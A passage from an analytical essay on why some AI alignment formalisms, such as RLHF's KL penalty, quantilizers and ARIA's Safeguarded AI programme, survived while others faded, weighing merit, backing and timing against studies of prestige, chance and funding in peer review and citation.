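ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that he already thought he would probably select none of the teams, because he expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon.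 When the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, he quickly agreed to stop.

*Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog Azimuth, reported that all but a few of the teams designing the underlying mathematics had been cut off from the main project and could do as they liked. ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical infrastructure and made cybersecurity the main application. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

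In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would do more good by spending the £18 million on tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity was a natural place to start, because an American defence programme had already shown that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a manned helicopter. That work had been slow and expensive, but AI might make it cheaper.

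Dalrymple was blunter on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He still considers the original scheme technically feasible, and estimates that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks with answers specific enough for it. But it relied on every organisation with dangerous amounts of computing power cooperating. He no longer expects this, partly because of reports that China has a crash programme to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment. In 2022 he predicted that the research would take five to ten years, and he now thinks it needed to be ready by now.

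Timing therefore explains much of the change. Faster AI progress made the planned machine-learning work look unnecessary and left too little time for the larger strategy. ARIA could fund mathematicians, but the strategy also needed an agreement between governments, which funding couldn't secure. The proof-checking part survived because a single hospital or software company can benefit from it even if nobody else takes part.

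### Too little backing, or backing withdrawn

| Formalism | Main strength | Backing | Survival by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Exact definition that Q-learning already meets | DeepMind, Oxford, UAI conference, press | The word, now with other meanings |
| Impact measures | A charge for side effects that nobody listed | DeepMind, Oregon State, NeurIPS | A little research |
| Iterated amplification | Supervision of work too large for one person to check | OpenAI | Vocabulary and parts of later oversight methods |
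| Assistance games | A robot that learns and defers because it is unsure of its goal | Berkeley, Open Philanthropy, NIPS | Active research, no full version in products |
| Power-seeking theorems | A correct and general proof | NeurIPS | Citations and some further research |
| Safeguarded AI | Guarantees that cover untested conditions | £59 million from ARIA | Active research with narrower aims |

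Someone who credits backing could object that most of these formalisms never had enough of the right kind. Press coverage and conference papers don't pay for engineers, and no laboratory is known to have given impact measures or assistance games a team and a large language model for several years, as OpenAI did for RLHF. The objection is fair, and these cases can't rule out success with far more investment. But it also makes the backing explanation harder to test, because its defenders can always say that an unsuccessful formalism needed more.

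Withdrawal of backing is also hard to interpret, because backers tend to leave projects that look unpromising. At ARIA, Dalrymple had concluded that the machine-learning work was losing its value before anyone suggested stopping it, so the withdrawal resulted from that judgment. The order of events is less clear at OpenAI. Christiano left before anyone had tried iterated amplification thoroughly on a strong model, and the published record doesn't show whether the company would have taken it further if he had stayed.

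Irving kept working on debate at his next employers, while Christiano moved on from iterated amplification to other theoretical problems. With an equally persistent advocate, amplification might have had its own large experiment by now. But debate is also easier to try, because its judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas amplification needs someone who can divide a hard question into easier parts.

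## What measured studies say about the effect of prestige, money and chance

Each alignment formalism has only one history, so nobody can find out how iterated amplification would have done with a more persistent advocate. Researchers who study science have sometimes come close to making this kind of comparison in finance, biology, internet engineering and pop music. They have shown reviewers the same paper under different names, or followed nearly identical papers after one author became more famous. These studies didn't cover alignment and mostly counted acceptances or citations, but they give a rough idea of how much prestige, luck and money can matter, and under what conditions.

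### Famous names in peer review

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited 3,299 researchers to review the same finance paper for a journal. Its authors were Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. The editor showed each reviewer Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

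The main comparison used 313 reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before seeing any name. Rejection was recommended by 23% of those who then saw Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's name. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although both were the same in every version.

Because the text never changed, differences in quality can't explain these results. But the study tested one paper at one journal, and few pairs of co-authors differ so much in fame. Reviewers also usually learn the author's name before they accept an invitation. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were milder, and the remaining difference from anonymous review could have been due to chance. Smith's advantage remained, so the evidence that his name helped is stronger than the evidence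 that Inoua's hurt.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested a whole conference, on web search and data mining. They randomly divided 242 reviewers into two equal groups. One group could see authors' names and institutions (single-blind review) and the other couldn't (double-blind review). Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group. The team then modelled the chance that a single-blind reviewer would score a paper positively. In simplified form, the model is

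$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q + \beta_2 w$$

where *P* is that chance, *q* is the paper's quality according to the double-blind reviewers, and *w* is 1 if the paper has, say, a famous author and 0 otherwise. If names didn't matter, β₂ would be zero. Instead, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook) by 2.10. An average paper with none of these advantages had about a 14% chance of a positive score. A famous author would raise that to 21%, and a top company to 25%.

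The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how many final decisions would have changed. It may also overstate the effect of names, because *q* is an unreliable measure of quality. Double-blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. If papers from top companies really are better, *q* will capture only part of the difference, and the rest will appear in the model as favouritism towards the company's name. With two reviewers who agree this weakly, that would be roughly 45% of the difference.

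Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, simulated conferences with unbiased reviewers and showed that the WSDM test could report a bias half the time or more, although it was supposed to do so at most 5% of the time. They also pointed out that reviewers had chosen which papers to bid for, so the single-blind and double-blind groups may have reviewed papers for different reasons. Single-blind reviewers had favoured papers from top institutions when bidding. They claimed only that the method couldn't establish the WSDM finding, not that the finding was wrong.

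A historian of alignment formalisms could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the historian rates each formalism's merit by the strength of its theorems and finds that, among equally rated formalisms, those with large backers survived more often. The backing may have helped them survive, or the backers may have noticed a merit that the rating left out, such as how easily the KL penalty fits into a training run.

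Other studies of how authors' names affect peer review have had mixed results. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites an observational study that found a bias towards top-ranked institutions at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. But an experiment with abstracts from several disciplines found, as its title puts it, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. In the largest early experiment, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Hiding names made no significant difference to authors at the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?*, published by Information Matters, reports that hiding names reduced prestige bias less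 than the researchers had hoped and made reviewers disagree with one another more. Reviewers who can see names may agree partly because they all rely on the same reputation.

### Attention to new proposals

Several alignment formalisms first appeared as preprints or forum posts, so they had to attract readers before they were reviewed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet, works in a similar way. Anyone can submit a proposal, and an email announces it to the members. Between 2000 and 2003, clerical staff sometimes replaced authors' names in these emails with "et al.", usually because they were overwhelmed just before a meeting. The first page of the proposal still listed every name.

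Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used these omissions as a natural experiment. They compared proposals by chairs of IETF working groups, whose position is roughly that of a journal editor, with proposals by other authors. Hiding a name might go with a lower publication rate simply because authors had rushed to submit before a meeting. To allow for this, they calculated

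$$\text{value of a chair's name} = (\text{fall when a chair is hidden}) - (\text{fall when others are hidden})$$

If publication rates fell by four percentage points when "et al." hid a chair's name and by one point when it hid someone else's, then showing a chair's name would raise the publication rate by three points more than showing another author's name.

The study covered 3,719 proposals from individuals, of which 6.9% became official IETF publications. Simcoe and Waguespack estimated that having a chair's name in the email could explain up to two-thirds of the chairs' advantage. Omitting the name had a measurable effect, but the true share could be quite different because the estimate depends heavily on 127 proposals in which "et al." hid a chair's name.

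The effect disappeared for 1,326 proposals from working groups, which had often commissioned the work themselves. Of these proposals, 47% became official publications. Names therefore mattered when members were choosing what to read, but not when a group had already committed to the work. Among proposals from individuals, those with a chair's name visible also drew more email discussion and went through more revisions. A famous name can thus improve a proposal as well as its reception, because other people's comments help the authors fix it.

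Simcoe and Waguespack also checked whether chairs were getting weak work published. If so, the chairs' published proposals should have been less useful on average. IETF members cited them more than other authors' proposals, possibly out of deference. Patents and academic articles, whose authors had less reason to flatter a chair, cited both kinds about equally. The test is rough because it compared averages, while favouritism would mostly affect borderline proposals. Still, it suggests that reading the chairs' proposals first was a reasonable way for busy engineers to find good ones.

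The IETF results suggest that authors' names most affected how alignment formalisms fared when readers were first deciding what to look at. Names probably mattered less once somebody had paid for a close examination, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's research.

### Citations after a major honour

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for equivalent work, which he called the Matthew effect. The effect is hard to test because famous scientists may also do better work, partly thanks to having more money. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, examined appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which bring American biomedical researchers both prestige and a large research budget. They looked at papers the scientists had published before their appointments, since the new money couldn't have improved those.

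The team matched each Hughes scientist's paper with one by a scientist who had won a lesser prize early in their career, producing 3,636 pairs. The papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with a similar number of authors and almost the same number of citations up to the Hughes scientist's appointment. If the Hughes scientist's paper then gained more citations than its match, the honour was the likely cause.

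Overall, the honoured researchers' papers gained only a small, brief citation advantage over the matched papers. The clearest gain was for papers from the year just before the appointment, which received 24 more citations over the next ten years than the matched papers' average of 68. The honour therefore moved a typical paper from about the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Older papers gained little or nothing.

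Comparisons that don't account for differences between papers can overstate the effect of prestige. Azoulay and colleagues first compared papers published after the appointments, matching scientists by past success but not matching the papers by journal. The Hughes scientists' papers received about 12% more citations. When the team compared only papers from the same journal, more than a third of the difference disappeared, so some of the apparent effect of status came from differences between the papers.

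Among papers from the year before the appointment, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer topics, for papers that drew on several fields, and for scientists who had been less eminent. In all these cases readers had less information besides the author's reputation by which to judge a paper. Alignment formalisms tend to be new, draw on several fields and appear outside prestigious journals, so reputation may affect them more than it affected the average paper in this study. Their inventors can also differ much more in reputation than the scientists Azoulay and colleagues compared, who had all won important prizes, because some alignment theorists publish under pseudonyms on forums.

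### Luck in selection

Chance, as well as prestige, can lead to different outcomes for equally good papers. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS (then called NIPS) sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. One accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. If the committees had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 11. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Because the sample was small, Tomkins and colleagues give a range of 38–64% for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept.

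The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions. Two committees judged each of 882 papers and disagreed on 23% of them. If the organisers had rerun the process, about half of the accepted papers would again have been different ones.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often researchers had cited the papers. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among the rejected ones. Reviewers could apparently recognise weak papers, but not predict which of the good ones would be influential.

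This noise makes a well-known study of prestige harder to interpret. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them, using invented authors and institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. Prestige may have helped these articles the first time, but journals that reject most submissions might well have rejected many of them the second time even under their original names.

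Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper. If a good paper has a 50% chance at each conference, and the decisions are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of acceptance within three attempts. A single rejection is therefore unlikely to end work on a formalism unless its inventor gives up or runs out of money. Bad luck does less harm when an employer can wait, which is one way backing may have helped debate.

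Luck has more lasting effects when people copy one another. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in 2006 with Music Lab, a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

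The researchers measured each song's appeal from the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. In the eight worlds where visitors saw counts, successful songs were more dominant, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th in appeal came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, the results became more unequal and harder to predict. The experiment showed, with real people, the increasing returns that economists had described in theory.

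In a follow-up experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became partly true, because visitors followed it, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. This gives some support to the view that merit eventually wins, though less for formalisms that are good but not among the best.

Music Lab is a better model of how researchers pick topics and terms than of how training teams pick methods. Downloading a song was free, and a visitor who followed the crowd to a mediocre one lost a few minutes. Following others in topics and terms also takes little effort, and poor choices may go unnoticed for years. A training team that copies a bad method can lose weeks of computing time, and will probably notice.

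### Company money and citations

Prestige and luck can affect an idea that needs no funding. Much of the argument about backing concerns money, where the evidence is weaker because nobody has assigned company funding at random. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) sorted 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders that the papers acknowledged.

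| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The gap is large, but two other figures in the study make it look more decisive than it is. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% of the other groups. They appear to have calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours the smallest group, the company-funded one. They also write that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation. The share of variation is the square of that, or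 about 1.8%.

The study's title also mentions greater insularity, meaning that company-funded papers tend to cite one another. The share of their citations that went to other company-funded work was about two percentage points above the average for the three groups. The other two groups favoured papers from their own group even more, so this is weak evidence that company funding has made research insular.

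The study cannot show that company money caused the extra citations, because it compares different papers by different people. Companies may choose researchers who are already successful, or topics that are already becoming popular. Their grants may come with data, computing power and engineers. Some company papers introduce tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, and researchers cite these papers because they use the tools. The citation comparison doesn't adjust for an author's record or a paper's subject. It also relies on acknowledgements, which often omit support such as free access to a model.

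*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 papers from leading journals. About half had at least one author with recent ties to a company that owns a social media platform, and those papers received roughly twice as much attention as the others. The team could not tell whether better data, publicity or the kind of researcher that companies choose to support explained the difference.

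Company money can change a field even if companies mainly choose researchers who would have done well anyway. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. These researchers don't change their minds, but they publish more, win promotion and train more students, so their approach becomes more common. A laboratory that hired only researchers interested in learning from human feedback could change alignment research in the same way, even if each had chosen the subject independently.

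### The same discovery at a university and a company

The business scholar Michael Bikard found a way to compare institutions while holding the idea constant. Two teams sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time and publish it separately. Later authors tend to cite the two papers together, which makes such pairs possible to find. Bikard looked for discoveries that one team had made at a university and another at a company, and checked which of the two papers inventors cited in their patents.

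Inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university paper than its company twin. Bikard argues that inventors can't read everything, so they give less attention to academic work because they expect it to be less useful to them. This study is more relevant to alignment formalisms than most of the others because it compares institutions rather than individuals and follows ideas into technology. But the effect is moderate and based on a few dozen discoveries. Twin papers are also never identical, and a company's version may have described the practical uses more clearly.

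Inventors can also learn of a discovery from one paper and cite the other, so a missing citation doesn't mean an idea went unused. And if either twin paper is enough to spread the idea, it may spread just as well when inventors ignore one of them. In that case the institution affects who gets the credit more than which ideas survive. Alignment has at least one near-twin. The quantilizer appeared both at MIRI and in a mainstream conference paper on planning, and neither version led to wide use.

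### From acceptance and citation to use

Acceptance and citations are reasonable measures of whether research on a formalism continued and its vocabulary lasted. The studies make it likely that backing has mattered for those kinds of survival. The effect needn't be large at any one stage, because small biases can add up across an institution, as *The present and future of peer review* points out. Suppose a formalism must find readers, get into a conference, win a grant, attract a second team and persuade a laboratory to try it. If a well-known group has a 60% chance at each stage and an unknown group with an equally good idea has a 50% chance, their chances of passing all five are 7.8% and 3.1%, so the well-known group is about two and a half times as likely to succeed.

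Prestige should have more influence on which training methods engineers try first than on which they keep, because engineers can test a method for themselves. An engineer who adds a KL penalty sees what happens to the reward and can remove the penalty the same week, whereas a reviewer who gives a Nobel laureate the benefit of the doubt may never learn whether the paper deserved it. The IETF results fit this, since names lost their effect once a working group had taken up a proposal, but nobody has measured the effect for training methods. Testing also helps only if somebody tries the method, so engineers who never hear of a formalism, or who assume that a forum post can't contain anything useful, won't learn whether it works.

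Another reason to be cautious in applying these results is that Huber and colleagues changed only the name on a finished paper, and Azoulay and colleagues deliberately excluded the effect of research money. Besides a respected name, OpenAI gave RLHF engineers, computing power and customers' prompts, which made the method itself better. Changing the name on a paper about quantilizers could show whether readers have underrated it, but not what quantilizers would have become after several years of the same support.

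## Why the explanations are hard to separate, and what could separate them

When OpenAI paid engineers to work on RLHF, it improved both the method and the method's chances of survival. A historian who finds a good method with a rich backer can't tell from that alone whether its quality attracted the funding or resulted from it. More cases of the same kind won't fully solve this problem, because merit, backing and timing affect one another.

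### How the causes affect one another

In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. For alignment formalisms, arrows run from a formalism's traits, backing and timing to its survival. A large enough sample would show how much each cause contributed if these were the only arrows, but there are several others.

A formalism's traits attract backing, because funders like problems on which they can expect progress. UK AISI, for example, tells applicants that learning theory can help to "frame alignment problems in more tractable terms". A formalism that gives newcomers something to measure within a few months is more likely both to be useful and to win the next grant.

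Backing also improves a formalism's traits. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the same effect in machine learning models. Once a class of models becomes well known, researchers do more follow-up work on it and find better settings, so its results improve. Other people then often assume that the class was better all along.

*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) gives a similar example from grant-making. One researcher wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, but has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no news organisation to work with. Another wants to study a popular English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible. But if panels keep deciding this way, the smaller language will remain poorly studied because it lacks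 earlier research.

Timing affects both a formalism's traits and its backing. Fast chips and good language models made the KL penalty easy to compute, and those models' success brought money into alignment research. Timing is therefore a confounder, because useful traits and generous backing could appear together even if neither caused the other.

Finally, early survival attracts more backing. According to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*, researchers who win prestigious Swiss grants and prizes tend to win again, mostly because of their past successes. Similarly, a formalism that people still discuss after five years is a safer choice for a funder than a forgotten one.

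These arrows form loops, so a historian has to put dates on them. A formalism's traits in 2018 may affect its backing in 2019, which affects its traits in 2021. But people usually describe a formalism as it is now, after the backing has changed it.

Even a complete graph would leave open how to assign credit. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) discusses a similar question in discrimination law. An applicant's sex may affect a hiring decision directly, if the employer prefers men, or indirectly, through the qualifications the applicant was able to get. A court cares about the direct effect, but the total effect includes both.

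The total effect of a formalism's good traits includes the help of any backers those traits attracted. If funders always backed the formalisms with the best traits and nothing survived without a backer, backing would be indispensable, but anyone who knew the traits could predict every survivor. Supporters of both explanations could then claim to be right while agreeing on every fact. Backing is a separate explanation from traits only where formalisms received it for other reasons, such as which researcher happened to work at which laboratory.

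### Twenty invented formalisms

The invented numbers in this table show how much depends on a few cases. A "strong" formalism is one with useful traits, such as being computable and easy to measure.

| | Backed | Unbacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5 of 6 survived | 1 of 2 survived |
| Weak | 1 of 2 survived | 0 of 10 survived |

Six of the eight backed formalisms survived (75%), compared with one of the 12 unbacked ones (8%). But most of the backed formalisms were strong and most of the unbacked ones were weak, so this comparison partly measures strength.

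A fairer comparison looks at strong and weak formalisms separately. Backing goes with a gain of 33 points among the strong and 50 among the weak. Since 8 of the 20 formalisms are strong and 12 are weak, the weighted average is

$$\frac{8}{20}\left(\frac{5}{6}-\frac{1}{2}\right)+\frac{12}{20}\left(\frac{1}{2}-0\right)\approx 0.43$$

or 43 points. About a third of the apparent effect of backing has disappeared.

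However, traits and backing explain the data in the table equally well. The survival rate was also 67 percentage points higher for strong formalisms than for weak ones, and the gap is again 43 points when strong and weak formalisms are compared separately among the backed and the unbacked.

If strength attracts backing, the 43 points leave out some of what strength achieved. Pearl defines a "natural direct effect" for this situation:

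$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_{x^*}\bigr]$$

Here *Y* is survival, *x* means strong and *x*\* means weak. *Z* with the subscript *x*\* is the backing a formalism would have received if it had been weak. In the example, one in six weak formalisms had backing. If strong ones had been backed at the same rate, about 56% of them would have survived, compared with 8% of the weak ones. The direct effect is therefore 47 points, and the rest of the 67 points comes from the extra backing that strong formalisms attracted.

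A simpler method gives a result that depends on the level of backing chosen. It fixes backing at that level for every formalism and subtracts the resulting effect of strength from the total. Strength adds 33 points if every formalism has backing and 50 if none does, so the subtraction gives either 33 or 17. *BayesGmed* (2022), a guide to software for this kind of analysis, warns that such a difference may not be the indirect effect when the direct effect varies in this way.

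All these calculations assume that nothing else, such as timing, affects both backing and survival. They are also very sensitive to how single cases are classified, because only two formalisms are strong and unbacked, and one of them survived. If a historian decided that this one had died out, the adjusted effect of backing would rise from 43 points to 63, and backing would look like nearly the whole explanation. If the historian instead decided that the other had survived, the effect would fall to 23, and backing would look like a fairly modest part of the explanation.

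### Four problems with the evidence

A larger table would be less fragile, but it could still be wrong in ways that more cases wouldn't correct.

Measuring survival by use in laboratories is partly circular, because a formalism survives in this sense only if a laboratory adopts it, and adoption in a product is also a form of backing. Perhaps one of the strong survivors in the example had no support until a company adopted it because it already worked. Moving that formalism to the unbacked column lowers the adjusted effect from 43 points to 35. Historians can reduce the problem by counting only support that came before adoption. Measuring survival by continued research doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody usually has to pay for the research.

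Forgotten work is also missing from the sample. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in studies of grants. Funders score every application, but researchers usually learn what happened only to the funded ones. One study of whether disagreement among reviewers predicts citations covered 227 funded applications out of 2,063. Applications that one reviewer loved and the others disliked were especially likely to be missing.

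Failed alignment formalisms can disappear from the record whether or not they had backing. A laboratory may abandon an internal project without publishing anything, and a good forum post may attract no readers. Adding four forgotten, weak formalisms that failed despite laboratory backing to the example lowers the adjusted effect of backing to 22 points, while adding four strong ones that failed without backing raises it to 58. Nobody knows which kind of forgotten failure is more common.

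Some ideas survive under another name. Best-of-*n* sampling puts the same cap on harm as a quantilizer, though an engineer can use it without having heard of quantilizers. Quantilizers count as survivors if the historian requires only the same guarantee, but not if the historian requires a documented line of descent. If the quantilizer is the strong, unbacked failure in the table, counting it as a survivor reduces the effect of backing from 43 points to 23. A historian could also wrongly count a formalism as a survivor because its name survives. For example, people still use the word "interruptibility" for ideas that have little to do with Orseau and Armstrong's definition.

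People also judge strength after they know the outcome. In 2026 it is easy to see that a KL penalty suits gradient descent, because thousands of engineers have used one. If two of the strong, backed survivors in the example looked weak when they first appeared, and look better now because of hindsight or later fixes by their backers' engineers, the historian should have counted them as weak. That would raise the adjusted effect of backing to 60 points.

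### Whether tractability belongs to the formalism

A formalism's tractability, meaning how easily people can make progress with it, can change while its mathematics stays the same. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives the example of the analytical engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837 and that users could, in theory, have programmed to perform any calculation. Babbage never built it, partly because he struggled to make parts that were precise enough. Engineers rediscovered several of his ideas about a century later, when electronics could put them into practice.

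Software matters as well. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research used symbols and logical rules, which suited the popular programming languages LISP and Prolog. Hooker argues that this fit helped keep the approach popular for so long. People building neural networks mostly had to write them in lower-level languages until better tools appeared in the 1990s and 2000s. An alignment researcher in 1980 might well have found a formalism based on logic more practical than one based on neural networks.

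Present-day models could have a similar influence. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for transformers, the usual design for language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model typically refines a whole passage in several steps. Most current language models provide the token probabilities needed to calculate a KL penalty, but diffusion models generally don't provide the exact probability of a finished answer. If diffusion models had become the standard, engineers would have had to approximate the penalty, and it would seem less suited to language models.

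Some limits are permanent, though, such as the one Garrabrant and colleagues proved on predicting how long a logical inductor will take. Tractability therefore depends partly on the formalism itself and partly on how well the tools of its time suit it.

This weakens one argument for the trait explanation. Someone in 2018 who predicted the survivors by checking which formalisms ran on existing software would have been judging the period as well as the mathematics. A correct prediction would support timing about as much as traits. It would support backing only if the backers had created the relevant tools. OpenAI and DeepMind did develop some of the algorithms behind RLHF, but the chips it runs on were originally made for video games.

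It may be more useful to ask how much time and money it would take to make a formalism tractable. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years. Writing a program for small problems can take far less, as the mentoring group that built an infra-Bayesian agent showed. If making a formalism tractable would take little time and money and nobody has done it, lack of backing is a good explanation for its disuse. If it would take an enormous amount, or if a theorem rules out what users need, the formalism's traits are a better explanation.

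The effort required can also fall without anyone working on the formalism itself. Levine cites a 2026 workshop paper by Duclaux and colleagues that uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to formalise part of the theory of cooperation between programs that read each other's code. Better proof tools make it easier to work on the situations where logical induction might be useful, even though Lean's developers were not trying to revive it.

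### Symmetry and inevitability

Sociologists and philosophers have argued about similar questions for fifty years. In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor proposed that sociologists should explain successful and failed ideas by the same kinds of cause. He was objecting to histories that attributed success to being right and failure to politics or prejudice. Anyone following this "symmetry principle" would have to consider traits, money and timing in every case. They could not explain RLHF's success entirely by its merits and infra-Bayesianism's disuse entirely by neglect, or attribute RLHF's success to OpenAI's money and the quantilizer's failure to its traits.

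The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that beliefs can have different kinds of causes. Accepting a theory after weighing the evidence is a different process from accepting it out of loyalty, so a historian may need to explain the two cases differently. Fehér (1996), in *BAD ARGUMENTS AGAINST A GOOD CASE*, argues that Laudan's reasoning was fallacious and didn't refute the principle.

Bloor's principle seems to leave room for merit as an explanation of which training methods survived. Experimental results can cause engineers to keep a method or drop it, so the same kind of cause can explain both outcomes. But many unused formalisms never had a serious test.

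Another dispute is whether the results of science were inevitable. The philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether any successful investigation of a subject would have reached the same results as the actual one did. Kinzel surveys the answers in *State of the field* and finds that both sides struggle to support theirs with historical evidence.

People who think science could have gone differently face what Hacking called the "put up or shut up" challenge, which is to show an equally successful alternative. They can answer that the demand is unfair, because developing another physics would take a whole scientific community. But that answer makes their claim very hard to test.

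People who think the results were inevitable have the opposite problem. Light travels at about 186,000 miles per second, but Ole Römer's seventeenth-century observations led to a figure of about 140,000. Hacking pointed out that it is nearly a tautology to say Römer would have found the modern value with modern equipment and no mistakes.

The claim that someone else would have invented RLHF anyway can become empty in the same way. It is more plausible if we assume that another company had a large language model, people to rate the model's answers and a product to improve, but each assumption makes that company more like OpenAI.

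Discoveries that look independent can be misleading evidence that an idea was inevitable. Three botanists seemed to rediscover Mendel's laws of heredity separately in 1900, but Kinzel cites work by the historian Gregory Radick showing that they had influences in common and had all come across Mendel's work earlier. The various routes to the KL penalty were also connected.

In *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, Martin (2013) recommends asking which part of science could have been different and what it depended on. For RLHF, the date of the first successful chatbot probably depended on a few people at OpenAI, but the use of human judgments in some form did not.

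In *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, Aylward objects to treating inevitability as the default view. In alignment, this would mean not assuming that unused formalisms failed on merit just because nobody has proved otherwise. But alignment researchers are better placed than historians of physics to answer Hacking's challenge, because a small team could often test an abandoned training method without having to create another science.

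### Tests that could help

The cheapest way to avoid hindsight bias is to record judgments before the outcome is known. Organisers could collect 30 new formalisms, remove the names of authors and institutions, and ask six experts to rate each one on computability, measurability and the other traits. They would publish the ratings and check which formalisms had survived after five and ten years. Because the list would be fixed in advance, it would still include the formalisms that failed. At three hours per review and $150 an hour, the ratings would cost about $81,000.

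Ratings of this kind have some predictive value. Wang studied 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and compared several ways of choosing extra papers from them, equal to 10% of the number accepted. The papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random selection would have. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after allowing for the average score, did no better than chance. Organisers should therefore average several ratings instead of relying on one enthusiastic reviewer. However, Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and citations don't show whether anyone used the work.

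Experts might recognise a formalism even without its author's name, since the field is small. They might also disagree about what to look for. The forum post *Agent foundations* describes its author's research as not mathematics or science in the usual sense, and suggests that this is one reason many people don't understand it. The Open Philanthropy reviews of MIRI's work show this difficulty, and the advisers also knew whose work they were judging.

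Even perfect ratings of the formalisms' strength, uninfluenced by which ones survived, would not isolate the effect of backing, because funders could still favour formalisms for reasons the ratings did not cover.

Another test could use paired discoveries like those Michael Bikard studied. As London Business School's *What makes your ideas succeed?* explains, researchers normally see only the opportunities that somebody took, whereas a pair can include one version that succeeded and one that didn't. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard published a list of 10,927 pairs. Other researchers can choose how similar two papers must be, based on how often later authors cite them together, how close their texts and publication dates are, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

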